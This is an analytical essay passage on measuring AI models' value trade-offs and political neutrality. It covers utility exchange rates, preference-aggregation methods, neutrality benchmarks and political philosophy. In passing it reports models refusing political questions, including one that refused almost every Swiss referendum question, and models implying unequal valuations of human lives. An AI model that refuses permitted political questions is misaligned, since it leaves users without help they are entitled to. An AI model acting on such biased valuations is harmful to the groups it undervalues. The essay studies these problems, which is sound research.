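In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues measured the exchange rates implied by a model's choices, then tried to replace the model's preferences with those of a population.

Their measurements began with the same kind of forced choice between "A" and "B". They put each pair to the model in both orders, usually ten times, and treated the utility of an outcome $x$ as a random number with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then $\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve and

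$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

They fitted the means and variances to the model's answers, then used the means to draw the logarithmic curves that gave the exchange rates. If a curve fitted badly, they dropped that good from the analysis.

Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, played every member of the citizens' assembly. Mazeika and colleagues drew a profile for each member from the 2023 American Community Survey, with an age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state of residence. They assigned each member a political party using published figures for each state, and hid party, income and marital status from the other members.

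Ten citizens considered each question, with two turns of discussion. On each turn, one randomly chosen citizen made a comment of one to three sentences, so at most two of the ten spoke. All ten then read the discussion and voted for one of the two outcomes. The assembly's preference was the share of votes for each outcome.

Mazeika and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match those shares. If $p$ is the share of citizens who voted for outcome A, the loss on that question is

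$$-p \log P(A) - (1-p) \log P(B)$$

where $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ are the model's probabilities of giving each answer. This is lowest when $P(A) = p$, so a six-to-four vote trains the model to answer "A" 60% of the time. The questions came from 373 outcomes, with 12,745 questions for training and 3,187 for testing. Before training, the model agreed with the assembly's majority on 41.7% of the test questions, which is worse than tossing a coin. Afterwards it agreed on 79.6%. Mazeika and colleagues also report less political bias, which they judged by where the model fell on a map of policy preferences.

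The method clearly changes what a model prefers, but it is less clear that the new preferences are the public's. If Americans split 60 to 40 on a question, ten people drawn at random would produce a majority for the less popular side about one time in six, and a tie one time in five. The larger problem is that the votes are one language model's predictions of what people with certain census traits would say, rather than answers from real Americans. When Fulay and colleagues had models vote on behalf of fictional people, the models' own leanings sometimes showed in the votes.

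The test also doesn't show how retraining affects value trade-offs, and Mazeika and colleagues report no exchange rates for the retrained model. The rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life came from GPT-4o, which they did not retrain. Because the test questions used the same 373 outcomes as the training questions, a good score may partly reflect what the model had learned about each outcome from other pairs.

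### Exchange rates that move with the wording

A critic who reran some of the measurements with the published code objected that the exchange rates depended heavily on the wording. The original questions offered a choice such as 600 Christians saved from terminal illness or 500 Muslims saved, without saying what would happen to the group not chosen. When the critic changed the questions to say that the other group would die, the number of American lives that GPT-4o's choices implied were worth one Japanese life fell from 6.2 to 1.7. The rate between Christians and atheists fell from 5.9 to 1.4.

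The study's lead author replied that the two wordings describe different situations. He said the original was meant to compare the states of the world implied by a piece of news, and he would not expect the same utilities if a question specified that the other group dies. He agreed that the paper should have been clearer about this. He also accepted that a model has no single utility function, and said that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

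The critic answered that, in that case, the original figures do not measure the value of a life. News that someone in the United States has survived malaria also implies that someone there caught it, which is rare and may mean an outbreak. A model could therefore prefer similar news from Nigeria without valuing Nigerians more. This seems right, and it makes the ten-to-one figure much less alarming. But the reworded rates were not exactly one to one, and the critic was unsure whether the remaining gap was more than noise.

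Mazeika and colleagues did test other changes to the questions. They translated them into seven languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, asked "which would you select?" instead of "which do you prefer?", and placed questions after long passages of software code. The utilities from different versions were highly correlated. None of these changes spelled out what happens to the group not chosen, however, and a high correlation can conceal large changes in exchange rates. If two goods have utility curves $a \ln N + b_i$ and $a \ln N + b_j$, the rate between them is

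$$\frac{N_j}{N_i} = e^{(b_i - b_j)/a}$$

Halving the gap between $b_i$ and $b_j$ reduces a rate of 10 to about 3.2 without changing the order of the goods. If quantities account for most of the variation in utility, the correlation may hardly change.

Later studies also find that models' choices are stable within one set-up but change greatly between set-ups. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the basic measurement on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's deployment context changes how it ranks countries. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked models how much money a user should accept in return for an inconvenience. Switching from English to another language usually raised the amount, in some cases by up to a hundred times.

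So when a developer tries to give a model the public's exchange rates, the model's agreement with the public on one form of question is weak evidence that it will apply those rates to other forms. People surveyed about gun permits might answer in terms of delays to buyers, while the deployed model is given a bill, a budget or a user's question in Spanish.

### Training for proportion or spread

Standard training can also turn a narrow majority into near-unanimity. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the trained model gives reply $y$ with probability

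$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\kappa}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability and $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer one reply, 40 prefer the other, and the original model gave each equally often. The fitted scores differ by $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41. If $\kappa$ is 1, the trained model gives the more popular reply 60% of the time. If $\kappa$ is 0.1, the odds become $1.5^{10}$ to 1, and the model gives it 98% of the time. A developer might adjust $\kappa$ to improve the writing without considering that it also decides how often the minority's view appears.

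Real models show a similar narrowing. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) reviews studies in which RLHF concentrated a model's answers to survey-style questions on a few options.

Researchers who want to avoid this try to preserve disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three aims. In *Overton pluralism*, a reply presents the range of reasonable views. In *steerable pluralism*, the model can adopt a particular view on request. In *distributional pluralism*, the model gives each answer as often as people in some reference population do, so a 60–40 split among people becomes a 60–40 split among replies.

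*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) pursues the third aim by training on data that records how people's values are distributed on every question. An earlier method combined several models, each representing a community such as Democrats or Republicans, and weighted each by its community's size. According to the 2026 paper, this assumes that each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. The same objection applies to the simulated citizens' assembly.

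Siththaranjan and colleagues preserve the disagreement in the reward model with *distributional preference learning*, which estimates a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and it detected where the two standards conflicted without data on which standard each rater had used. A developer could use the same method to find replies that divide raters on abortion, but would still have to decide what to do with those replies. Avoiding every reply with a wide range of scores would favour cautious, middle-of-the-road answers, which are also a political position.

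Another approach aims for proportional influence among the raters. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrow the lottery that organisers use to select real citizens' assemblies. Their "hard panel" trains only on the choices of a group drawn at random to meet demographic quotas. Their "soft panel" keeps everyone's choices but weights each rater by the chance, $q_i$, that the lottery would select them. If $L_i$ is the training loss on rater $i$'s choices, then

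$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i \in \text{panel}} L_i\right] = \sum_i q_i L_i$$

so the soft panel has the same loss as the average over all the panels that the lottery could draw. With a single quota, such as one for women, this gives the same relative weights as ordinary survey reweighting, and it has the same weakness, since the women who rate chatbots may differ from other women.

Sana and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and compared them with a 75-clause constitution written by a representative American panel. They report that representative raters produced models closer to the panel's values. Using representative raters corrects whose choices are included, but leaves open how training combines them. With the standard loss function, training on a perfectly representative panel's choices still ranks replies by average win rate, and the forty opponents of a waiting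 period remain a minority of forty in a hundred.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that a group's influence in ordinary RLHF is proportional to how often its preferences appear in the data, so training neglects small groups even when their members agree among themselves. It proposes learning a separate reward for each pattern of preference instead of a single combined reward. This narrowed the gaps between groups in a controlled experiment, but the method still needs a rule for choosing which reward applies when the model answers.

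If each user's own preferences determine the trade-off rate, people on each side of the gun debate get replies that suit them, and the developer never has to choose between them. That works for conversation, but not for a system that recommends whether a state should adopt a waiting period, because the same law applies to everyone. Reproducing the spread of opinion doesn't help much there either, since a model that approves a bill 60% of the time and rejects it 40% of the time leaves the recommendation to chance. For the model to give the same recommendation each time, the developer has to reduce the spread to a single rate, which again means choosing an average.

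## Testing whether the trained model is politically neutral

A developer who has trained a model on a population's average value trade-offs still has to find out whether the model favours one side. Some researchers compare a model's answers with public opinion, and others ask people on opposite sides of an issue whether they approve of the answers. AI companies mostly check whether the model helps equally with matching requests from the left and the right. The United States government has its own definition of neutrality for the AI it buys. A model that states the average view can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

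### Closeness to public opinion

Opinion-matching studies give a model the questions from a survey and compare its answers with the public's. When the possible answers run in order, for example from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", one way to measure the gap is

$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left| F_{\text{model}}(k) - F_{\text{public}}(k) \right|$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible answers, and $F(k)$ is the share of responses at or below the $k$th answer. $D$ is the smallest average number of steps people's answers would have to move along the scale to match the model's.

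Suppose the public splits 60 to 40 in favour of waiting periods on a yes-or-no question. A model that answers yes 60% of the time has a $D$ of 0, one that always answers yes has 0.4, and one that always answers no has 0.6. A model that matches the spread of opinion has the lowest $D$. Among models that always give the same answer, the one that gives the median answer has the lowest $D$, and with two options the median is the majority's answer.

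In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) compared models directly with majorities by giving nine models the official summaries of 48 Swiss federal referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026 and asking them to vote. One model refused almost every time. Of the other eight, GPT-5.4 agreed with the result most often, on 97.9% of the votes, and Grok 4.20 least often, on 60.4%. To match the public perfectly on this measure, a model has to side with the winners every time, even though their share was sometimes as low as 50.4%.

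Some models' training data may have included the vote results. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement on votes held after a model's release, but he had few such votes to check. A model can also match the public for reasons that have little to do with opinion. Grok, for example, rejected 45 of the 48 proposals and still agreed with the voters on 29 of them.

Even a perfect match would show only that the model represents a population accurately. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that studies comparing models with public opinion do not argue that the public's distribution of views is neutral. If 90% of a country wanted an official religion, the best-matching model's answers would favor one too, and members of other religions would have good reason to call the model biased. The match also depends on every earlier decision about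 whom to count and how to ask them.

Other tests compare a model with a fixed centre instead of the public. The Political Compass Test, online since 2001, turns agreement or disagreement with 62 propositions into a position on an economic axis and a social one. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, see no reason to assume that its zero point matches the average view of today's public in any country. They also worked out the test's scoring from 372 sets of random answers, and found that a model that answers at random scores at the centre on average. A score near zero may therefore mean that the model holds moderate views or that it is answering at random.

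### Approval from both sides

Stray and colleagues propose a standard that does not refer to the average opinion. They call an answer neutral if people on both sides of an issue approve of it as much as possible and about equally. Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the two sides' average approval of answer $y$. The first step is to discard every answer that some other answer beats with one side without doing worse with the other. The answers that remain form the *Pareto frontier*, $\mathcal{P}$, and the neutral answer is the one on it with the smallest gap:

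$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \left| s_1(y) - s_2(y) \right|$$

Without the first step, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as neutral.

The formula doesn't include the sizes of the two sides, so if approval within each side stays the same, the neutral answer is the same whether the public splits 60–40 or 90–10. This gives minorities much more weight than any average of the population's views would. Stray and colleagues note that approval could instead be proportional to each side's size, but they prefer equal approval because they think neutrality is meant to keep both sides' trust. Population still matters for deciding which positions count as sides, since they suggest including a position when enough people hold it, whether or not it seems plausible in the abstract.

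To test the idea, they chose 20 issues that divide Americans and wrote a question for each that splits people into two sides. On abortion, the sides are "legal in all/most cases" and "illegal in all/most cases"; on guns, the sides are stricter control and broad Second Amendment rights. They then collected 200 questions on these issues, almost all from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to highly charged in either direction.

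Five models answered each question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 wrote three more answers to each, one arguing for each side and one balanced. The balanced answer had a brief opening, a paragraph of equal length for each side, and a closing that took no side, all within 150 words.

The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans through Prolific, including slightly more conservatives than liberals. Each participant stated a position on four randomly chosen issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The table gives average agreement with "I approve of this AI response", where 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree". The last column gives the share of issues on which that answer counted as the neutral one.

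| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Neutral by this definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
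| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

Each side's approval of the balanced answers was less than 0.1 below its approval of an answer written to support its own position. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. Stray and colleagues describe this as high approval, although 0.60 is closer to indifference than to "agree". Only GPT-5.4 wrote balanced answers, so the study doesn't show how well other models would do with the same instructions.

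Grok's usual answers looked almost perfectly even on average because their leans on different issues cancelled out. Liberals liked them better on abortion, affirmative action and a universal basic income, while conservatives liked them better on deportation, transgender athletes and taxes on the wealthy. The answers were on the Pareto frontier for only one issue in 20.

Participants' comments help explain what won over people who disagreed. Of the comments on highly rated balanced answers, 88% praised a calm and respectful tone, 66% praised the presentation of both sides, and 40% said the answer was impartial even though it went against the participant's own view. These figures are approximate because a language model sorted the comments. Some people strongly disliked a balanced answer because they thought the other side did not deserve a hearing. One participant wrote that there were not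 two sides to the question of school vouchers and that supporters were simply wrong.

About 7% of the comments on strongly disliked balanced answers objected to cost-benefit reasoning about moral questions, which the commenters found dehumanising. People would probably raise that objection more often if a model justified its advice on abortion by citing the population's trade-off rate.

### Slant as readers perceive it

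Researchers can ask people which way an answer leans instead of whether they approve of it. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans then rated the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw a slant in models from seven of the eight companies.

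One question was whether to keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolishing it would promote fairness and show that human life is always valuable, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. People saw this answer as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted and better, and were more willing to use the models. A Google model, for example, gave strong arguments on both sides and noted that there was no consensus.

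Both studies found that most models lean towards liberals, but their results for Grok differ. Westwood and colleagues' respondents thought the models from xAI, which makes Grok, were the second most left-leaning, whereas Stray and colleagues found almost no overall gap in approval. The studies used different versions of Grok, so the model may have changed. The first study also measured perceived slant, while the second measured approval. A model that refuses to discuss abortion, for example, shows no slant towards either party, but people on both sides may find it useless.

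Stray and colleagues also sorted people by their position on each issue, not by party. This matters because more than half of the participants gave both liberal and conservative answers across the four issues. For instance, a Republican who opposes the death penalty belongs on the liberal side of that issue.

Hall warns that perceived neutrality is not always desirable. Readers may think an accurate statement is slanted, and cautious answers can favour the status quo. An approval test has the same weakness if people on one side dislike an accurate answer. Stray and colleagues expect misleading arguments to lose approval from the people those arguments work against, but leave the question for future research.

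### Matched requests from left and right

AI companies rarely have thousands of people rate each new model, so they use other models as judges. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite political perspectives, such as an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one defending Republican healthcare policy. A model passes a pair if it engages equally well with both requests, with similar depth and evidence. The test separately measures how often the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

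| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic ran the comparison itself, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. It published the test so that others could repeat it, and checked a sample of the verdicts with GPT-5, which agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair was even-handed. Human judges in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The two models disagreed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

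Agreement between two models doesn't show that either is right, because both may lean the same way. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they recognised 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content. Labelling news is a different task from comparing two essays, but these results are a reason to check automated judges against people from both the left and the right.

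Anthropic has since reported that a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, is substantially more likely than its predecessor to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. This is useful, but it doesn't by itself show that the model treats both sides equally, since a model could add more objections to one side's essays than to the other's.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in wording. GPT-5 scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias, and looks for five faults:

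- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate and the user didn't ask for only one
- refusing a political question without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. The worst scores among the earlier models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The models answered strongly charged liberal questions less neutrally than strongly charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most conversations aren't about politics, so that figure is weak evidence about bias in political ones.

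When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it said it wanted the model to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue" (Axios, *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows*, 2025). According to Meta, Llama 4 refused under 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% before (EMARKETER, *Meta steers Llama 4 away from left-leaning answers, loosens topic restrictions*). In Anthropic's test it refused 9%, the highest rate of the six models. The companies used different questions and settings, which could explain the difference, so a single refusal rate means little on its own. Meta says it tested its later model, Muse Spark, against its policies "to ensure ideological balance".

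These tests are also part of a political dispute. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its results while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", and experts told Axios that Meta seemed to be catering to the right. A company's motives may influence which faults it chooses to measure, though they don't make its measurements wrong.

### The federal definition

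In July 2025 the White House order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* required AI systems from government contractors to be "ideologically neutral". Under the order, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma that a model must not favour.

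The word "intentionally" makes this partly a test of neutrality of aim, which outsiders cannot observe directly. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall objected that the administration had not explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid government censorship. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget gave agencies guidance on applying the order. The guidance relies mainly on vendor documents, such as usage policies and model descriptions, and sets no score that a model must reach.

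### When the test changes the result

Even when people agree on a standard of neutrality, the choice of questions can change the result. Before turning to the referenda, Barmettler had 66 models answer Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps Swiss voters compare their views with candidates'. He then compared the models' answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models agreed most with the left and least with the right, as earlier studies had found.

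That pattern disappeared on the referenda. On the Smartvote questionnaire, the eight models that answered both sets of questions agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party. On the referenda, they agreed with the Centre party 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which parties it would agree with on the referenda.

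Barmettler's preferred explanation is that people and models may support a principle but reject a specific bill once its drawbacks are clear. Left-wing parties propose more changes, so a model that rejects most proposals will look less left-wing without moving to the right. This explanation fits Grok and Mistral, which rejected 94% and 83% of the proposals, whichever side made them. It fits the other six less well, because they voted yes about half the time. Eight models are also a small sample, and the questionnaire allowed four answers while the ballot allowed two.

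Some models' answers also depended on the language of the question. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on nearly 98% of the votes, but Mistral did so on only half. Mistral voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and on 82% of those it answered in Romansh, though it refused many of the Romansh questions.

Debevc and colleagues found similar effects on the Political Compass Test. They tested eight models with 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and other details. On average, most models landed on the libertarian left, but their positions shifted significantly with the instructions, the language, the answer format and whether the model was asked to explain itself before choosing. Barmettler cites a seemingly contrary finding by Sakhawat and colleagues, that differences between models explain over 90% of the variation in scores and wording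 explains under 2%. The two results are compatible if wording rarely changes which of two very different models is further left, but does change where each one lands. In that case, these tests are more reliable for ranking models than for judging whether a particular model is neutral. A developer who can choose the test after seeing the results could also pick one that makes its model look neutral.

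### A model that states the median view on abortion

In a hypothetical population, 25% of people want abortion to be legal in all cases, 35% want it legal in most, 25% want it illegal in most, and 15% want it illegal in all. The median answer is "legal in most cases", and a developer trains a model to give that answer whenever someone asks whether abortion should be legal.

By the measure of distance from public opinion, the model does as well as any model with a fixed answer can:

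$$D = |0 - 0.25| + |1 - 0.60| + |1 - 0.85| = 0.80$$

A model that always answered "illegal in most cases" would score 1.00, and one that always answered "legal in all cases" would score 1.30. A model that gave each answer as often as the public does would score 0, but it would give different users opposite advice.

The median answer would probably do badly on the approval test. Sixty of the hundred people are on the "legal" side and forty on the "illegal" side. Nobody has tested this exact answer, but in Stray and colleagues' study, answers that argued one side scored about 0.75 with that side and under 0.5 with the other. Some of the 25 who reject any restriction might dislike it too. A balanced answer would do better, though balance lowered approval more on abortion than on any other issue in the study. Conservatives' approval of the balanced abortion answers was 26 points lower, out of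 100, than their approval of answers that argued their own side. Readers asked about slant might well call the median answer left-leaning, however many people agree with it.

The model could still do well on Anthropic's test if it wrote equally good essays for and against abortion rights when users asked for them. But it would be taking sides, and Anthropic trains Claude to discuss perspectives on abortion and gun control without doing that. OpenAI's judge would mark the answer down for expressing a political opinion, whether 51% or 90% of the public shared it, and perhaps also for leaving out the other side.

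The model would avoid most of these penalties if it reported "legal in most cases" as the middle view among the people surveyed, without endorsing it, and set out the arguments on each side. But a system that must recommend a vote on a bill has to take a side.

The model may or may not comply with the federal order. The developer intentionally trained it to take a position on abortion, which looks like a breach. But he chose a method and let the public supply the position. If the model tells users where the position comes from, he could argue that they can readily see it.

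In a country where most people want abortion to be illegal in most cases, the same procedure would produce a model that gives that view as its answer. Each model's answer would be as close to its own public's views as a fixed answer can be, but OpenAI's test would penalise both models for stating an opinion.

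## Whether a fair procedure makes a neutral result

The developers in the two countries could defend their models in the same way. They didn't choose the model's answer on abortion, they counted every respondent once, and they would have built in the opposite answer if the public had given it. A critic could reply that a large part of each country rejects its model's answer. Both descriptions are accurate, so the dispute is over whether a fair count makes the resulting answer neutral.

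### Three reasons for asking everyone

Baum distinguishes three justifications for building an AI on society's views instead of its designers'. The *procedural justification* is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Baum quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who held that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". A developer who sets the gun-permit rate to 1,000 himself has the only vote, whereas if he uses the median of a hundred people's answers, including his own, he has one vote in a hundred.

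The *abstention justification* is less high-minded. Some designers would rather not wrestle with ethics, so they pass the problem to society. There is a respectable version of this, since every moral theory so far has met serious objections and a designer may doubt that he can pick the right one. But he can abstain only if society has a single view to give him. The hundred answers about gun permits yield anything from about 2,500 to 1,000,000, depending on the formula. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that pooling people's judgements relocates moral commitments, often out of sight, without removing them. (This is Kevin Baum, not the Seth Baum who set out the three justifications.)

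The *wise crowd justification* is that many people's combined views are likely to be better than one person's. Baum points out that this requires a standard of "better". If the standard is the crowd's own view, the argument is circular. If it is some other ethical view, somebody had to choose that view before consulting the crowd, which the procedural justification was supposed to prevent.

The procedural and wise-crowd justifications have different implications when the crowd's answer is appalling. A developer who trusts the crowd because it is usually right has grounds to overrule it, while one who thinks people are entitled to a say has to accept the answer or find another reason to refuse it. Whether the crowd is wise depends on how likely its members are to be right. Under a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, if each of 101 people independently has a 55% chance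 of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time, but if each has a 45% chance, that falls to about 16%. Nobody can tell which case applies to abortion without already knowing the right answer.

The claim that averaging is neutral therefore has to rest mainly on the procedural justification.

### May's theorem

Giving everyone a say doesn't settle how to count their votes. For a choice between two options, May (1952) proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* that simple majority rule is the only method that meets a few modest requirements.

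Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, sets out the result for $n$ people choosing between options $x$ and $y$. Let $D_i$ be 1 if person $i$ prefers $x$, −1 if she prefers $y$, and 0 if she is indifferent. A decision rule is a function

$$D = f(D_1, D_2, \dots, D_n)$$

where $D$ is 1 if the group chooses $x$, −1 if it chooses $y$, and 0 if there is a tie. Two of May's four conditions are anonymity and neutrality in the voting theorist's sense. With only two options, neutrality means that if everyone's preference reverses, so does the result. The other two are:

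- *Decisiveness*: the rule gives exactly one result for every possible set of answers.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if the result is a tie or favours $x$, and one person moves towards $x$ while nobody else moves, the result is $x$.

Simple majority decision, in which the option with more supporters wins, meets all four conditions, and no other rule does.

In the gun-permit example, sixty people support a waiting period and forty oppose it. Suppose first that twenty of the sixty are indifferent, which leaves forty on each side. If everyone's preference reverses, there are still forty on each side, so anonymity requires the result to stay the same. Neutrality requires it to reverse, so it must be a tie, the only result that stays the same when reversed. If one of the twenty then goes back to supporting the waiting period, positive responsiveness breaks the tie in favour of the waiting period,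 which still wins as the other nineteen go back too. Any rule that meets the conditions therefore gives the sixty their way.

So a method can be both impartial and majoritarian. The median approves exactly the bills that would win a majority vote, so it is May's rule applied to every possible bill. Critics can object that the median is majoritarian without showing that it is biased, and a proof that it is unbiased would not answer their objection.

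The theorem covers less than it may seem to, because it assumes that the result depends only on which side each person is on. The geometric mean also depends on how far apart people's answers are, so it can treat everyone alike and still reject bill B, which sixty of the hundred support. Quadratic voting also falls outside the theorem, because its result depends on how strongly people feel. Random dictatorship fails the decisiveness condition because the same answers can produce different results.

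Other familiar rules are deliberately non-neutral. Requiring two-thirds of the votes to change a law gives the existing law an advantage over any replacement. A constitutional right similarly favours respecting a freedom over infringing it. Many people regard such protections as fair, so they do not always prefer a rule that favours no option in advance.

With more than two options, there is again more than one rule to choose from. *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (2006) extends May's conditions to these cases and uses them to defend plurality rule, under which the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. Suppose 30% of people want abortion to be legal in all cases, 25% want it legal in most, 20% want it illegal in most, and 25% want it illegal in all. Plurality rule selects "legal in all cases", while the median is "legal in most cases", though both methods count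 each person once.

### When the counted views are unfair

A developer can truthfully say that the formula favoured no position in advance, but the positions did not start with equal support. The survey records opinion after years of schooling, preaching, advertising and campaigning, so whichever view has gained most from these influences starts with more supporters. Fisher and colleagues argue that what one culture regards as neutral another may regard as biased, and that the ideal of neutrality itself favours tolerance and civility, values that not everyone shares.

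An average can also preserve a prejudice. In 2021 Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a language model that judged everyday situations. They trained it on crowdworkers' judgements, taking the majority view of three workers as the correct answer. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, call the general problem "the tyranny of the mean". Their example is hostility towards Roma people, which is widespread in Europe and the majority view in some areas. A model trained on a representative sample there could learn that hostility.

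Some arithmetic shows how this can happen even if the survey is perfectly fair. Suppose 95 people count a harm to a Roma person as half as bad as the same harm to anyone else, and five Roma respondents count the two as equal. The median weight on the harm to a Roma person is 0.5 and the arithmetic mean is

$$\frac{95 \times 0.5 + 5 \times 1}{100} = 0.525$$

The survey counts each Roma respondent's answers fully, but the system gives Roma people only about half as much weight as others when it decides whom to protect. A procedure that counts everyone's answers equally can therefore still lead to decisions that treat people unequally. Baum raises a similar concern about farm animals, which have no say. Robots that learned how to treat livestock only from people could continue the abuse of the animals, or make it worse if they learned from managers, who feel less for the animals than farmhands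 do.

Talat and colleagues think that averaging moral judgements rests on a category error. At a livestock fair Galton described in 1907, the average guess of an ox's weight was very close to the truth. Nobody can check a moral answer the way anyone could check the ox's weight on a scale. This is a good objection to the wise-crowd justification. It is a weaker objection to the procedural one, because people can have a right to be heard on questions that have no measurable answer, and they often vote on such questions.

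Their other distinction, between description and prescription, matters more for neutrality. A survey describes what people think, while a model that applies those opinions to new cases prescribes what someone ought to do. "Most people here distrust Roma families" may be an accurate report, but a housing system that acts on that distrust discriminates against those families.

Moral opinion also changes. Many Americans once accepted slavery, and argument and dissent led later generations to reject it. A model fitted to one year's opinions does not reflect later changes, though a developer can repeat the survey. The developer could also remove prejudiced answers before averaging, and most people would probably want that. But doing so requires a standard for prejudice other than the average being corrected.

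### Rawls, Raz and Patten

Rawls wanted the state to be neutral in aim between *comprehensive doctrines*, people's overall views of life and of right and wrong, but he did not require these doctrines to do equally well under fair laws. To find fair terms, he imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own religion, wealth or values, rather than counting how many people held each view. Someone who doesn't know whether she will belong to the majority has good reason to secure everyone's basic liberties first.

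In *Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls asked which reasons citizens can properly give each other when their doctrines are irreconcilable. His answer depends on *reciprocity*, which means that people should offer terms they think others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. "This would prevent one death for every 50,000 people delayed" meets that standard, but "My scripture forbids guns" does not, at least on its own. Rawls accepted majority votes, but he expected people to vote on the basis of reasons they could share. An exchange rate doesn't include people's reasons. Someone who answers 1,000 because she fears a violent former husband affects the average in the same way as someone who answers 1,000 because he despises the government.

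Philosophers have questioned whether Rawls's starting point is neutral. Thomas Nagel, whom Patten quotes, objected that it seems to presuppose a liberal, individualistic view, in which the best thing to hope for is to pursue one's own path without interference. Michael Sandel's review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism* sets out the related objection that nobody can decide what justice requires without relying on some idea of the good. Abortion makes this objection hard to dismiss, because leaving each woman to decide what a fetus is already means rejecting the view that it is a person with a right to the law's protection.

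Joseph Raz, whom Patten names as a leading critic of state neutrality, doubted in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a government should aim for it. The critics mainly argue that a state may, at least sometimes, encourage ways of life because they are valuable. If so, an AI that accurately reproduces the public's rates may be reproducing a mistake. Raz also allowed that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and Fisher and colleagues take this as a reason to pursue approximations even though they think complete neutrality is impossible. Treating neutrality as a matter of degree helps more with comparing developers than with comparing rates, because people who disagree about guns will also disagree about which rate is closer to neutral.

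Patten defends neutrality as equal treatment, which need not lead to equal success. Suppose a town opens a field to any group that signs up. Many residents want to play softball, but too few want to play cricket to ever hold a game. In Patten's view the policy is still neutral, because it gives both groups the same right to the field.

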